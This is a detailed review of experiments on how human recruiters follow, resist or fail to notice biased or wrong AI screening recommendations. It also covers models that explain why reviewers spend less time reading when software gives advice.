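The resumes made it easy to follow the software's recommendations because the candidates were chosen to seem similarly qualified. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each occupation, and 40 people recruited separately rated how qualified each candidate seemed. The researchers used the four histories with the most similar ratings. These ratings were close for most occupations but differed noticeably among the four home health aides, and each resume had only about five ratings.

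Because the four candidates for the three places were equally good, a participant who followed the ticks gave the employer just as strong a shortlist as one who ignored them. If she saw no difference between the candidates and thought the software was even slightly better than chance, it was sensible to use it to break the tie.

Participants also had some reason to think that the AI had more information than they did. The instructions said that some details in the profiles had been redacted or altered to protect the candidates' privacy, so a participant could reasonably have assumed that the AI had access to the complete versions. Wilson and colleagues had in fact removed the employment dates, because the people who rated the resumes had used dates to judge quality.

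The experiment did not test whether people would interview a weak candidate because of a tick, since the one unqualified candidate always had a cross. It also does not establish the claim in Norton's article that the recommendations changed what participants believed about candidates' qualifications, because participants chose candidates without rating them.

Wilson and Caliskan interpret the result as a serious threat to people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume that participants who saw no recommendations relied on their own beliefs and values. Their interpretation is more convincing when a reviewer has a preference to give up. Someone who sees four interchangeable resumes and picks the ticked ones has given up little judgement, although she would surely want to know that the ticks depended on race.

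However, decisions that are harmless individually can be very unfair together. Without AI, White and non-White candidates for high-status jobs each had about a 75 percent chance of an interview. When the software recommended only White candidates, their chance rose to about 95 percent, while equally qualified non-White candidates' chance fell to about 55 percent. An employer who checked each shortlist for unqualified people would have found nothing wrong. Each participant also saw only one severely biased list, so they had little opportunity to notice a pattern.

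It is hard to say whether the participants over-relied on the software. They did in the sense that they gave weight to its ticks, which carried no information about merit, but they could not have discovered this from the resumes. The result is better evidence that human review fails to remove bias when candidates are similar than that people stop thinking when software gives advice.

### Excluded trials, forced choices and participants

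Wilson and colleagues started with 2,300 trials and analysed 1,526. They first removed 345 trials, or 15 percent, in which the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. This is a normal attention check, but here it could also have removed some of the people who relied most on the software. Someone who took the two ticked candidates without reading anything and chose a third at random would pick the unqualified candidate one time in three. The paper gives only the total number of these exclusions, so readers cannot tell whether they were more common with some lists than others.

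The other 429 trials came from the first wave of participants, who saw some neutral and moderately biased lists with the wrong proportions of recommendations. The researchers dropped these trials but kept the first wave's no-AI and severe-bias trials, after checking that the responses did not differ significantly from those of later participants. The error therefore does not affect the 90 percent figure, but it leaves much less data on moderate bias, the kind that Wilson and colleagues modelled on real systems.

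Participants had to choose exactly three people, which prevented them from choosing a balanced shortlist, so a slight inclination towards one group counted as much as a strong one. A participant who would have been happy with two White and two non-White candidates had to drop someone, and the software offered an easy way to decide whom. A real recruiter could often interview all four. But the rule also guaranteed at least one interview for the group that the software disfavoured. With only two places, participants who followed a severely biased list would have excluded that group altogether.

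The participants were ordinary internet users playing recruiters, and about 37 percent said they had never hired or managed anyone. The researchers did not find that those with experience were less likely to follow the software, but "hiring or managing employees" could mean having run a small team once. The candidates were fictional, and nobody's job depended on the choices. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters, and for designs in which people see scores or can choose as many candidates as they like. Two earlier experiments partly address these gaps.

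### Professionals who received wrong advice

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested what happens when the software recommends the worse candidate. They recruited 694 French professionals who took part in hiring at their own companies, just over half of them for three years or more. Each participant read a job description for an HR manager and two shortened resumes. One applicant matched the description exactly, while the other had less suitable experience, education, language ability and management skills.

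The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One received no advice. Two received advice from a human expert, the head of a recruitment agency, who recommended the better applicant to one group and the worse applicant to the other. The last two received advice from an algorithm, which was right for one group and wrong for the other. They believed a start-up called HR Predict had developed it. Participants then scored both applicants out of ten and chose the better one.

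Of the participants without advice, 35.8 percent chose the worse applicant, compared with 55.4 percent of those given wrong advice by the algorithm. This difference of almost 20 percentage points is the experiment's closest equivalent to the 41 points in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. With about 140 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 31 points. Participants without advice scored the better applicant about half a point higher than the worse one, while those with wrong algorithmic advice scored the worse one about 0.2 points higher.

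Wrong advice from the human expert had much less effect. Of the participants who received it, 40 percent chose the worse applicant, which is close to the share among those who received no advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux had predicted the opposite, because earlier research suggested that people distrust algorithms in decisions about other people.

However, the format of the advice may have mattered as well as its source. Participants received the expert's opinion as excerpts from phone conversations, while the algorithm ranked applicants by how well they matched the job. A ranking based on a matching rate may seem more precise than a remark on the phone, whoever produced it. The effect might have been different if the expert had supplied a matching rate or the algorithm had written a paragraph.

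Correct recommendations from the algorithm helped reviewers only slightly. The published totals imply that about 68 percent of reviewers who received them chose the better applicant, compared with 64 percent of those without advice. Because wrong recommendations hurt more than correct ones helped, the software would have to be right a little over 80 percent of the time just to leave reviewers no worse off than they were without it, if these averages held generally. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from one pair of resumes, but it shows that one wrong recommendation can cancel the benefit of several correct ones.

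Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious about concluding that a fifth of these professionals stopped using their own judgement. They point out that more than a third of the unaided participants also chose the worse applicant. The right choice was evidently not obvious to everyone. They add that some participants may have assumed that the algorithm had noticed something they had missed, and combined its advice with their own impression. These participants would still have relied too much on the algorithm, since its advice was wrong, but they would also have considered the applicants themselves.

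In an exploratory analysis of the experiment, participants with more recruiting experience were more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice, and more conscientious participants were less likely to. The finding about experience needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper describes this analysis as covering the 156 people who received wrong algorithmic advice, but reports 287 observations, which is the number who received any algorithmic advice.

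### Scores that reviewers can edit

The experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, published in September 2024, gave participants an easier way to disagree by letting them move any applicant's score up or down with a slider. They invited 260 German speakers to test a hiring algorithm. Nearly half were students, and about four in five had no experience in human resources. In each of two rounds, one for a manager and one for a software developer, participants saw eight applicants, each with a photo, a short description and a score from 0 to 100.

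The applicants came in pairs with equal qualifications. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair. The other half saw a biased version, in which the Turkish applicants scored about 10 percent lower than equally qualified Germans. After making their changes, participants saw two finalists and were asked whether they were satisfied. The researchers had chosen the finalists in advance, and in the biased version neither was ever Turkish.

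Participants corrected the biased scores more, by an average of 11.8 points compared with 9.5 for the unbiased scores, a small but statistically significant difference. They also expressed dissatisfaction with the finalists more often with the biased scores, in 156 of 260 responses compared with 130 of 260.

These figures show that people resisted the bias. The average changes for each applicant give a rough estimate of how much of it survived. Compared with participants who saw unbiased scores, those who saw biased ones raised the Turkish applicants a little and lowered their German counterparts. Together these changes narrowed the gap within each pair by about four points on average, out of a penalty of roughly ten, so more than half of the disadvantage remained after human review. The reduction ranged from about two points to nearly seven across pairs, so the average is only an approximation.

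The experiment also does not measure reliance in the strict sense, because no participants rated the applicants without seeing scores. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach treat fewer changes to the scores as more reliance, but a participant who leaves a score alone may agree with it. A difference in the number of changes between the biased and unbiased versions is much more informative than the number alone.

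The researchers also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits one's existing views. If participants did this, those with negative attitudes towards Turkish people would leave the biased scores unchanged more often. The researchers found little evidence of this. Only one of six correlations between attitudes and how much participants changed the scores was statistically significant, and it was weak. Participants with more negative feelings reported noticing the bias less often, but this analysis included those who saw unbiased scores and so had no bias to notice.

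### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that candidates were easier to tell apart from their resumes in some studies than in others. Wilson and colleagues made the four main candidates as similar as possible, so the tick was almost the only difference between them, and it moved choices by about 40 points. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux used candidates who really differed, and wrong advice moved choices by about 20 points. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also used equally qualified applicants, but displayed them together, with precise scores. A participant who saw two nearly identical descriptions with scores of 89 and 80 could spot the discrepancy without knowing anything about software development.

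Participants also had different ways to act on a disagreement. Someone who finds a score slightly unfair can raise it by three points with a slider, but someone with the same mild doubt who must choose three candidates out of five can only keep the selection or swap one candidate for another. Editable scores will therefore show many small corrections that a yes-or-no decision would hide. They may also preserve more of the software's influence, because people tend to adjust too little from a number they have already seen. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that it partly explains why participants made fewer changes for the software developer job, which they probably knew less about.

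The instructions may have mattered too. The German-speaking participants believed they were testing an algorithm, which invites people to look for faults. Wilson and colleagues told their participants that the researchers wanted to find tools that behaved like human decision makers. Some participants may have concluded that they and the software ought to agree. The four-minute limit in the US experiment is another possible cause.

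It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the participants themselves. The three samples came from different countries, and only the French one consisted entirely of people who hired for their companies. Professionals might resist advice better than the public does, which would help to explain why the effect in France was half as large as in the US. But the French participants also had a clearer reason to resist it, and no experiment here gave professionals and non-professionals the same task. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who were judging a skill with a right answer, sometimes overrode even perfect software, which again suggests that people follow recommendations less when they have their own basis for a decision.

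An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how much better one candidate is than the other and showing the same pairs with and without recommendations. If reliance fell steadily as the difference grew, reviewers would mainly be using the software to break ties. If they kept following it when the recommended candidate was plainly worse, automation bias would be a much better explanation. The French result lies between these two cases, because the worse applicant was less suitable but still believable.

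### What reviewers say and what they do

Reviewers do not reliably report how much a recommendation has influenced them. After the four trials, Wilson and colleagues asked participants how important the recommendations had been to their decisions. About 37 percent said very important, 49 percent moderately important and 15 percent not important.

When a severely biased list matched common stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs or non-White candidates for low-status ones, these participants' choices moved by only about 4 percentage points on average, so their denial was roughly accurate. When the list contradicted the stereotypes, their choices moved by about 49 points, as much as those of people who called the recommendations important. Norton's article mentions the shift of nearly 50 points but not the one of 4, which makes the denial look less reliable than it was.

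About 8 percent of participants called the recommendations poor, but their choices still shifted toward them. When the software recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without AI.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that sceptical people resist a list that fits a familiar stereotype because it looks obviously biased, but miss the opposite bias. This is plausible, but the numbers are small. Fifteen percent of 528 is about 80 people, and 8 percent is about 40. After these groups are divided by job type and direction of bias, some estimates come from only about ten participants. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory, and it is best read as a sign that denial can be wrong, with only weak evidence about when it is.

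Participants' answers about the recommendations are also hard to interpret because each person gave only one answer, covering all the recommendations, after making their choices. Someone who happened to disagree with the software might call it unimportant for that reason, and a person who followed one list and ignored another had no way to say so. Wilson and colleagues also did not ask whether anyone had noticed racial bias, so the university's suggestion that people may have recognised the bias and still failed to overcome it is a guess.

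The French professionals rated the human expert as more trustworthy than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, even when both gave wrong advice. Yet it was the algorithm's wrong advice that changed their choices. Participants who rated their own assessment above the algorithm's were more likely to have followed its wrong recommendation, which Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux attribute to overconfidence.

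Although the professionals trusted the algorithm less, they did not distrust it. They rated it about 6.5 out of 9 when it was wrong and 6.6 when it was right, which are both reasonably good marks and hardly differ. Their answers concealed an inability to tell when this algorithm had made a mistake, more than a secret faith in algorithms.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked participants directly whether they had noticed bias. Of the 130 who saw biased scores, 54 (about 41 percent) reported that the algorithm favoured German applicants. So did 15 of the 130 who saw unbiased scores, so some of the 54 may have suspected bias whatever scores they saw. The experiment only partly supports Wilson and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that people rely less on recommendations when they notice bias. Participants who noticed the bias were more often dissatisfied with the finalists, but they had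 not changed the scores significantly more than the others.

Some participants therefore seem to have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without realising that the mistakes followed a pattern. This is consistent with the reasons participants gave for disliking the finalists. Across both versions of the software, they asked for more applicants with a lot of previous experience 101 times, and for more applicants from different backgrounds only 44 times. A reviewer can improve a biased list for reasons unrelated to bias, and then truthfully report that she noticed no bias.

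## Why would reviewers spend less time?

Reviewers may let the recommendation replace their own reading, which is automation bias. They may sensibly read less because the recommendation already gives them some information. They may spend the time on other candidates instead. Or they may make less effort because nobody rewards it, or because they no longer feel solely responsible for the decision.

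All four explanations are consistent with a fall in viewing time, so an employer can't judge from timings alone whether to worry. The explanations lead to different predictions for when the software is wrong, when reviewers know how accurate it is, when more is at stake, and for candidates the software did not recommend. Researchers have tested only a few of these predictions in hiring, and the results of the one experiment that timed recruiters do not fit any of the explanations neatly.

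### When reading less makes sense

A recommendation from reasonably accurate software is evidence about the applicant, much like a reference from a colleague, so a reviewer who has one needs less evidence from the resume. Suppose a reviewer thinks an applicant is as likely to be suitable as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. She reads until the odds reach 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent, before deciding. Each section she reads, such as work history or education, multiplies the odds by 3. The odds are 3 to 1 after one section and 9 to 1 after two, so she reads two sections.

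A recommendation from software that is right 80 percent of the time, for suitable and unsuitable applicants alike, should multiply her odds by 4, because the software is right four times for every time it is wrong. With this recommendation, she starts at 4 to 1, and reading one block raises the odds to 12 to 1. She has read half as much as before and is slightly more likely to be right (92 percent compared with 90).

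Another reviewer thinks the same recommendation multiplies the odds by 9. She believes the odds are already 9 to 1, so she reads nothing. The true odds are 4 to 1, so she stops at a probability of 80 percent instead of 90 and makes twice as many mistakes as she meant to allow. Both reviewers saved time, but only the first was well calibrated, meaning that the weight she gave the recommendation matched its accuracy.

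Viewing time is a poor guide to calibration, though. Anyone who credits the recommendation with a factor of at least 3 but less than 9 reads one block, so an employer could not tell a slightly trusting reviewer from a slightly sceptical one by looking at a log. A reviewer who credits it with a factor of only 2 reads both blocks and ends at true odds of 36 to 1. She has read more than her own standard required, but an employer who judged reviewers by viewing time would think her the most diligent.

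The example makes two large simplifications. One is the assumption that all the evidence points the same way. If the software wrongly recommends an unsuitable applicant and each block of the resume divides the odds by 3, a calibrated reviewer who rejects at odds of 1 to 9 has to read four blocks, instead of the two she would need without the software. She loses time on the software's mistakes, so her average saving is smaller than the one-block case suggests.

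The other simplification is treating the recommendation and the resume as independent evidence, when the recommendation is usually based on the same resume. Suppose it rests entirely on the work history, and the reviewer then reads the work history herself. She has learned nothing new, so the odds are still 4 to 1, but if she counts the same facts twice, she will believe the odds are 12 to 1 and stop. She is again right only 80 percent of the time, even though she has read a whole block. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. In its model, the value of AI advice depends on both the AI's accuracy and how much its information overlaps with the person's, and in some cases the person would do better alone.

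Economists have modeled more generally why people might spend less time on a task when AI helps. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats a task as uncertainty to be removed, and assumes that human work time is proportional to the uncertainty the AI leaves. It also assumes that human and AI work are perfect substitutes, so nobody spends time reconciling the two. In the simplest model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), which assumes that the AI is fully reliable and the worker's skill is fixed, more AI assistance lowers effort and raises output. This pattern no longer holds once the AI is unreliable or the worker's skill can change.

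Most screening software is somewhat unreliable, so it matters a lot whether reviewers know how unreliable it is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what the AI can do, and finds that this misjudgement partly determines whether a better AI improves the joint result of worker and AI.

### When the recommendation replaces reading

The overconfident reviewer in the example relies too much on the software because she overestimates its accuracy, so telling her the correct figure should fix the problem. Automation bias in the strict sense is harder to fix, because a reviewer who stops looking once she sees a tick might do so whether the software was right 95 percent of the time or 70 percent.

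The best argument for this explanation is that attention is limited. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links automation bias to complacency, roughly monitoring an automated system too little, and explains both through attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A recruiter who screens applications between phone calls and interviews seems to be in a similar position. Skitka's participants followed most of the monitor's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy, which also suggests that the problem is more than a mistaken belief about accuracy.

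Automation bias and complacency may need different tests. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. They examine what happens the first time that previously correct automation fails in either way. In screening, wrong advice would lead to commission errors and missing advice to omission errors.

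People are complacent only if they check less than they should, so judging complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation by calculating how often an operator should look at each task. By this standard, people with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently. Nobody seems to have worked out an equivalent standard for how long reviewers should spend on a resume, which makes it difficult to call any particular viewing time too short.

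Automation bias may also leave viewing time unchanged. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to find defects in 320 blurred images of circuit boards. The students sharpened one small area at a time with the mouse, so the researchers could record how long they searched and how much of each image they uncovered. About half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first three-quarters of the task, but the robot missed five defects in the last quarter.

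Both groups searched for about the same length of time and uncovered roughly 90 percent of each image. But participants who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. Cymek and colleagues describe this as "looking but not seeing". The evidence is thin. It comes from 42 people and five defects, and the reported statistics imply a one-sided test; a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold. If the effect is real, a recruiter could open every section of a resume, spend the usual 20 seconds on it, and still take in less because of the tick at the top.

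### Dell'Acqua's model of effort

Dell'Acqua based his experiment on a mathematical model in which the reviewer chooses how much effort to put in. An applicant is either good or bad, and the software gives the reviewer a score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good applicants. A single number, *a*, sets the software's precision. When *a* is 1, the scores are meaningless, and as *a* rises, they separate good applicants from bad ones better.

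After seeing the score, the reviewer chooses whether to make the effort of reading the application. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Reading reveals for certain whether the applicant is good, but the effort subtracts *C*, leaving her with 1 − *C*. If she doesn't read, she picks the likelier answer, and her expected gain is the probability that it is right. She therefore reads only when the probability that the applicant is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, she reads the applications of people whose probability of being good is between 10 and 90 percent and follows the software on the rest. The upper limit is the same 9 to 1 as in the earlier example, but here it comes from the effort of reading rather than a standard she set.

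More precise software makes each score more informative, but it also pushes more applications past the reviewer's limits, so she leaves more unread. She is always right when the software is useless and she reads everything, or when it is perfect and she reads nothing. In between, she makes some mistakes on the applications she skips, so joint accuracy first falls and then rises as the software improves. The table shows what Dell'Acqua's formulas give when half of the applicants are good and *C* is 0.1.

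| Software's own accuracy | Applications the reviewer reads | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 94% | 20% | 98.9% |
| 97% | 10% | 99.3% |

Better software can therefore lower joint performance, as Dell'Acqua's theorem states, but the size of the loss depends on how much reviewers dislike reading (*C*). With these values the loss is tiny. Joint accuracy never drops below about 98.4 percent, even when the reviewer stops reading most applications. If *C* rises to 0.3, joint accuracy falls to about 91 percent at its lowest point, when the software is right about 75 percent of the time.

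The model assumes that the reviewer knows how precise the software is and calculates probabilities correctly. It treats interviewing a bad applicant and rejecting a good one as equally bad, and assumes that the reviewer makes either full effort or none. It also requires enough initial uncertainty about applicants that a reviewer without software would read every application, although Dell'Acqua does not state this explicitly.

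The most important assumption is that a reviewer who reads a resume learns the right answer. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption for simplicity and says that in a more realistic model, where effort only improves accuracy, the U-shaped curve would become J-shaped. But his recruiters without AI were right only 72 percent of the time, slightly less often than even his "bad" software. If careful reading is no more accurate than the software, a reviewer who reads less loses little accuracy, unless she would have noticed things the software missed.

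The same assumption leads to a second theorem, that algorithm aversion makes joint decisions more accurate. In the model, a reviewer who underrates the software reads more, and reading always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption rules out cases where the software is more accurate than the reviewer. His recruiters who received perfect recommendations were one such case.

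The model also does not predict his most striking result, that recruiters with the bad software spent about 50 percent longer than those with none. If reviewers without software read everything, software can only reduce reading. The model explains only why recruiters with the good software might spend less time than those with the bad software.

### What reviewers gain from checking

Dell'Acqua's reviewer values accuracy for its own sake. In most jobs, accuracy matters more to the employer than to the person doing the reading, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple rule for what follows. Let *P*(H) be the probability that the person gets the decision right alone and *P*(AI) the probability that the AI does. Solving the problem alone costs her λ in effort, a correct decision earns her a reward γ, and a wrong one costs her a penalty β. She accepts the AI's answer if:

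*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter is right 80 percent of the time when she reads carefully and the software is right 75 percent of the time. If the effort of reading counts as 1 point and the reward and penalty add up to 10, she accepts any software that is right at least 70 percent of the time, so she follows this software even though it is less accurate than she is. If the reward and penalty add up to 40, the cut-off rises to 77.5 percent and she reads the resume. Higher stakes make her more careful only if they matter to her, so a good applicant's disappointment does not enter the formula unless she cares about it.

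Improving the software weakens the incentive further. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, considers workers who can simply submit an AI's answer. It proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting them to do the work themselves grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose a recruiter needs 50 cents to make reading a resume worth the effort, and reading it always gives her the right answer. If the software is right 75 percent of the time, reading raises her chance of a bonus by 25 percentage points, so a bonus of $2 per correct decision is just enough. The bonus has to be $10 if the software is right 95 percent of the time, and $50 at 99 percent.

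But money was clearly not the only thing that motivated Dell'Acqua's recruiters. They could earn a bonus of up to $20, or about 63 cents for each of the 32 main applications. At their average rate of roughly $40 an hour, 20 seconds of their time was worth about 22 cents. If the bonus rose evenly with the number of correct decisions, 20 seconds of reading was worth it only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 35 percentage points. The software was already right 75 percent of the time, so reading could add at most 25 points. On this rough calculation, they would have accepted every recommendation unread if they had cared only about money, but they spent 30 seconds on each application.

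Many of the recruiters told Dell'Acqua that they mainly wanted to satisfy the client, and as freelancers they had a reputation on the platform to protect. A salaried recruiter with hundreds of applications to clear and no feedback on her decisions may have less reason to be careful. The experiment is evidence against a purely financial explanation but doesn't show incentives are unimportant.

### Shared responsibility

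People often make less effort when they share a task than when they do it alone, which psychologists call social loafing. One possible cause is diffused responsibility, where each person feels less accountable because someone else is involved. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* reports a study of 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams supported by software, in which diffused responsibility helped to explain why team size and physical distance affected loafing. A recruiter who sees applications after software has assessed them is in some ways like a second team member, and may assume that the software has caught most of the problems.

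*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested double checking between people. In one experiment, 57 participants searched images for a hidden letter, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. Some worked alone, some inspected first, and some inspected second, seeing marks they believed a partner had made. These marks were always correct for the first three-quarters of the task, then stopped appearing.

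Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. About two-thirds of that gap came from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, probably because they knew a partner would see their marks. Second inspectors did not search significantly less than people working alone, or find significantly fewer of the unmarked letters. These results only weakly support the idea that seeing someone else's answer makes people put in less effort.

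Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found stronger effects. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, participants who were also doing other tasks checked substantially less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. Other research found that people sometimes work harder than they would alone to make up for a weak partner. This is one of the few ideas that could explain why Dell'Acqua's recruiters slowed down when their software was mediocre.

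It is uncertain whether people feel this way about software. In the circuit-board experiment, participants who worked with the robot felt about as responsible for the result as those who worked alone, and both groups said they had tried hard. Social loafing could explain the lower detection rate of those who worked with the robot, as Cymek and colleagues suggest, but so could automation bias. The robot had been right for three-quarters of the session, so participants may have stopped expecting it to miss anything.

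### Attention that moves to other candidates

A reviewer may spend less time on some candidates to spend more on others. If she has an hour for a hundred applications, she can reasonably skim the obvious rejections and use the time she saves on people whose chances are less clear.

Dell'Acqua's formulas can produce this pattern if most applicants are unsuitable. If 5 percent are suitable and *C* is again 0.1, a reviewer with no software would reject everyone unread, because 5 percent is below her limit. A tick that multiplies the odds by 4 raises an applicant's chance of being suitable to about 17 percent, which makes the application worth reading, while a cross lowers it to about 1 percent. The software therefore increases the time she spends on recommended candidates, and she still spends none on the others. Real recruiters do read some applications without a tick, but the example shows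 that a recommendation can increase reading instead of replacing it.

Eye-tracking studies in other fields have found this shift in attention. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations. With explanations, people spent a larger share of their viewing time on the advice and a smaller share on the shift plan they were supposed to check, but the absolute time they spent on each did not reliably change. Everyone saw AI advice, so the comparison shows the effect of explanations, not of the advice itself.

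Radiology offers a closer comparison, because researchers can record the same doctors with and without AI marks. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) studied only three radiologists, who read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes highlighting possible lesions. The boxes changed how long the radiologists took, how soon they looked at a lesion and how much of the lungs they viewed. The preprint, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), also describes an earlier study of breast images in which AI support led readers to look longer at lesions and view less of the rest of the breast, while their diagnoses became more accurate. The preprint warns that the effect may differ between types of image and tasks, so recruiters may not behave the same way.

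The best test in hiring is *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* by Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025). They asked 142 people in Europe, recruited from an online work platform, to shortlist candidates for ten jobs each. For each job, participants had to choose one or three candidates from a ranked list of 10 or 20. The researchers recorded these choices but did not report how long participants looked at each candidate.

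If rank had no influence and the candidates were equally good, half of the choices would come from the bottom half of the list. The actual share was well below half in every condition.

| Condition | Choices from the bottom half of the list |
|---|---|
| Candidates of similar quality | 31% |
| Candidates of varied quality | 18% |
| Full profiles visible at once | 27% |
| Details hidden behind a click | 22% |
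| 10 candidates | 26% |
| 20 candidates | 23% |
| Participants told that an AI selected the candidates | 24% |
| Participants not told | 25% |

The 18 percent is the hardest figure to interpret, although it looks like the strongest sign of neglect. When candidates vary in quality and the ranking reflects this, those at the bottom are weaker, and a careful reviewer would choose fewer of them. The 31 percent is better evidence because Fabris and colleagues designed the candidates in that comparison to be about equally suitable. Most of the shortfall from 50 percent therefore probably comes from the candidates' position, though small differences in how suitable they seemed may account for some of it.

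Hiding details behind a click reduced choices from the bottom half of the ranking by five percentage points. Fabris and colleagues had expected the opposite, because showing every profile in full means more scrolling. Lower-ranked candidates may lose out because viewing them takes slightly more effort, which is consistent with weak incentives as well as redirected attention.

Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no detectable difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that people favour the top of a list because they defer to AI in particular. The test is weak, though, because participants were told that an AI had picked the candidates from 100 applicants, not that it had ranked them. In separate interviews, several of the 12 recruiters assumed that the list was sorted by something, such as experience or matching skills, without any mention of AI.

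In these interviews, most recruiters started at the top of the list and worked down, and some compared the rest with the first strong candidate. Four said that neither rank nor demographic information would affect their choice. When asked how other recruiters might behave, five stressed that candidates at the top get a closer look because time is short. These answers don't show how much time the recruiters would actually spend on the fifteenth candidate.

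Fabris and colleagues also changed the order of the same candidates. One ordering favoured candidates with European names, while another favoured those with non-European names to the same degree. Participants shortlisted non-European candidates 22 percent less often than Europeans in the first ordering and 1 percent less often in the second. Because the candidates were the same, the 21-point difference is good evidence that position affects who gets shortlisted.

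If attention depended only on position, candidates with non-European names should have gained as much from the top places as Europeans did, but they only drew level. Fabris and colleagues attribute this to attention discrimination, a theory in which reviewers look closely only at candidates who seem promising enough at first glance. Either a low rank or signs of foreignness can put a candidate below that threshold. Quality may also have played a part, because separate raters, who could not see names or employers, had scored some of the non-European profiles slightly lower. These candidates had foreign employers and described their experience in unusual terms. Candidates whose names were the only sign of foreignness did as well overall as Europeans.

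The experiment therefore shows that rank changes choices, plausibly by redirecting attention. Without viewing times, it can't show whether participants ignored the lower-ranked candidates or read about them and discounted them.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions for weak incentives and shared responsibility appear separately below because they differ when the software is poor. All of them assume that the rest of the task stays the same.

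| Explanation | Software is wrong | Reviewers know its accuracy | Stakes rise | Candidates it did not recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers follow it and read no longer than usual | Little change | Little change | A quick rejection, or no look at all |
| Sensible economy | Reviewers who find contrary evidence read longer and may override | Poorer software means more reading, but usually no more than without it | More reading for most candidates | A reliable cross saves as much time as a reliable tick |
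| Redirected attention | Reviewers catch mistakes where they look and miss them elsewhere | If accuracy is low, reading spreads further down the list | More time on close decisions | Less time at the bottom of the list, more for doubtful cases |
| Weak incentives | Reviewers miss mistakes that it does not pay them to find | Better software means less reading | More reading if the reviewer gains or loses personally | Very little reading, since wrongly rejected applicants rarely come to light |
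| Shared responsibility | Reviewers leave mistakes for the software to catch | Good software means less effort, and poor software may mean more than working alone | More effort if the reviewer has to answer for the result | Less effort if reviewers assume the software has checked them |

Researchers have tested how wrong recommendations affect reviewers' choices much more than how they affect viewing time. In Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's study, professionals chose the worse applicant more often after wrong advice, but they could have done so whether or not they read carefully. It would be useful to test whether reviewers spend longer on an application when the software has made a mistake. Dell'Acqua's data could probably show whether they do, but his published results do not separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

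Dell'Acqua also provides the most direct test of disclosed accuracy, and most of the explanations do not fit the results. Sensible economy predicts that recruiters with 75-percent-accurate software should read somewhat less than those with none, since even that software's recommendation justifies multiplying the odds by 3, but they read for longer. Sensible economy and weak incentives both predict that recruiters who know their software is right more than 99 percent of the time should hardly read at all, but these recruiters took about as long as those with no software. They may not have believed the figure, or may have felt that a client who pays for an hour's work expects some reading. Automation bias does not explain why the 75-percent group took longer either, because recruiters who let the software decide would have had no reason to. Working harder to compensate for a poor partner would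 explain it, but nobody has tested this explanation directly with recruiters.

None of the hiring experiments discussed so far both changed how much reviewers stood to gain or lose and timed them. Malin and colleagues came closest by telling participants they would have to justify their decisions, but this did not lead participants to open more pages.

For candidates the software did not recommend, the evidence covers page views and choices but not viewing time. Participants in Malin and colleagues' experiment often looked most at the top-ranked applicant, and those in Fabris and colleagues' experiment favoured the top half of the list. Both patterns fit redirected attention, but also automation bias and weak incentives. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether reviewers who spent less time on low-ranked candidates spent more on others or just spent less time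 overall.

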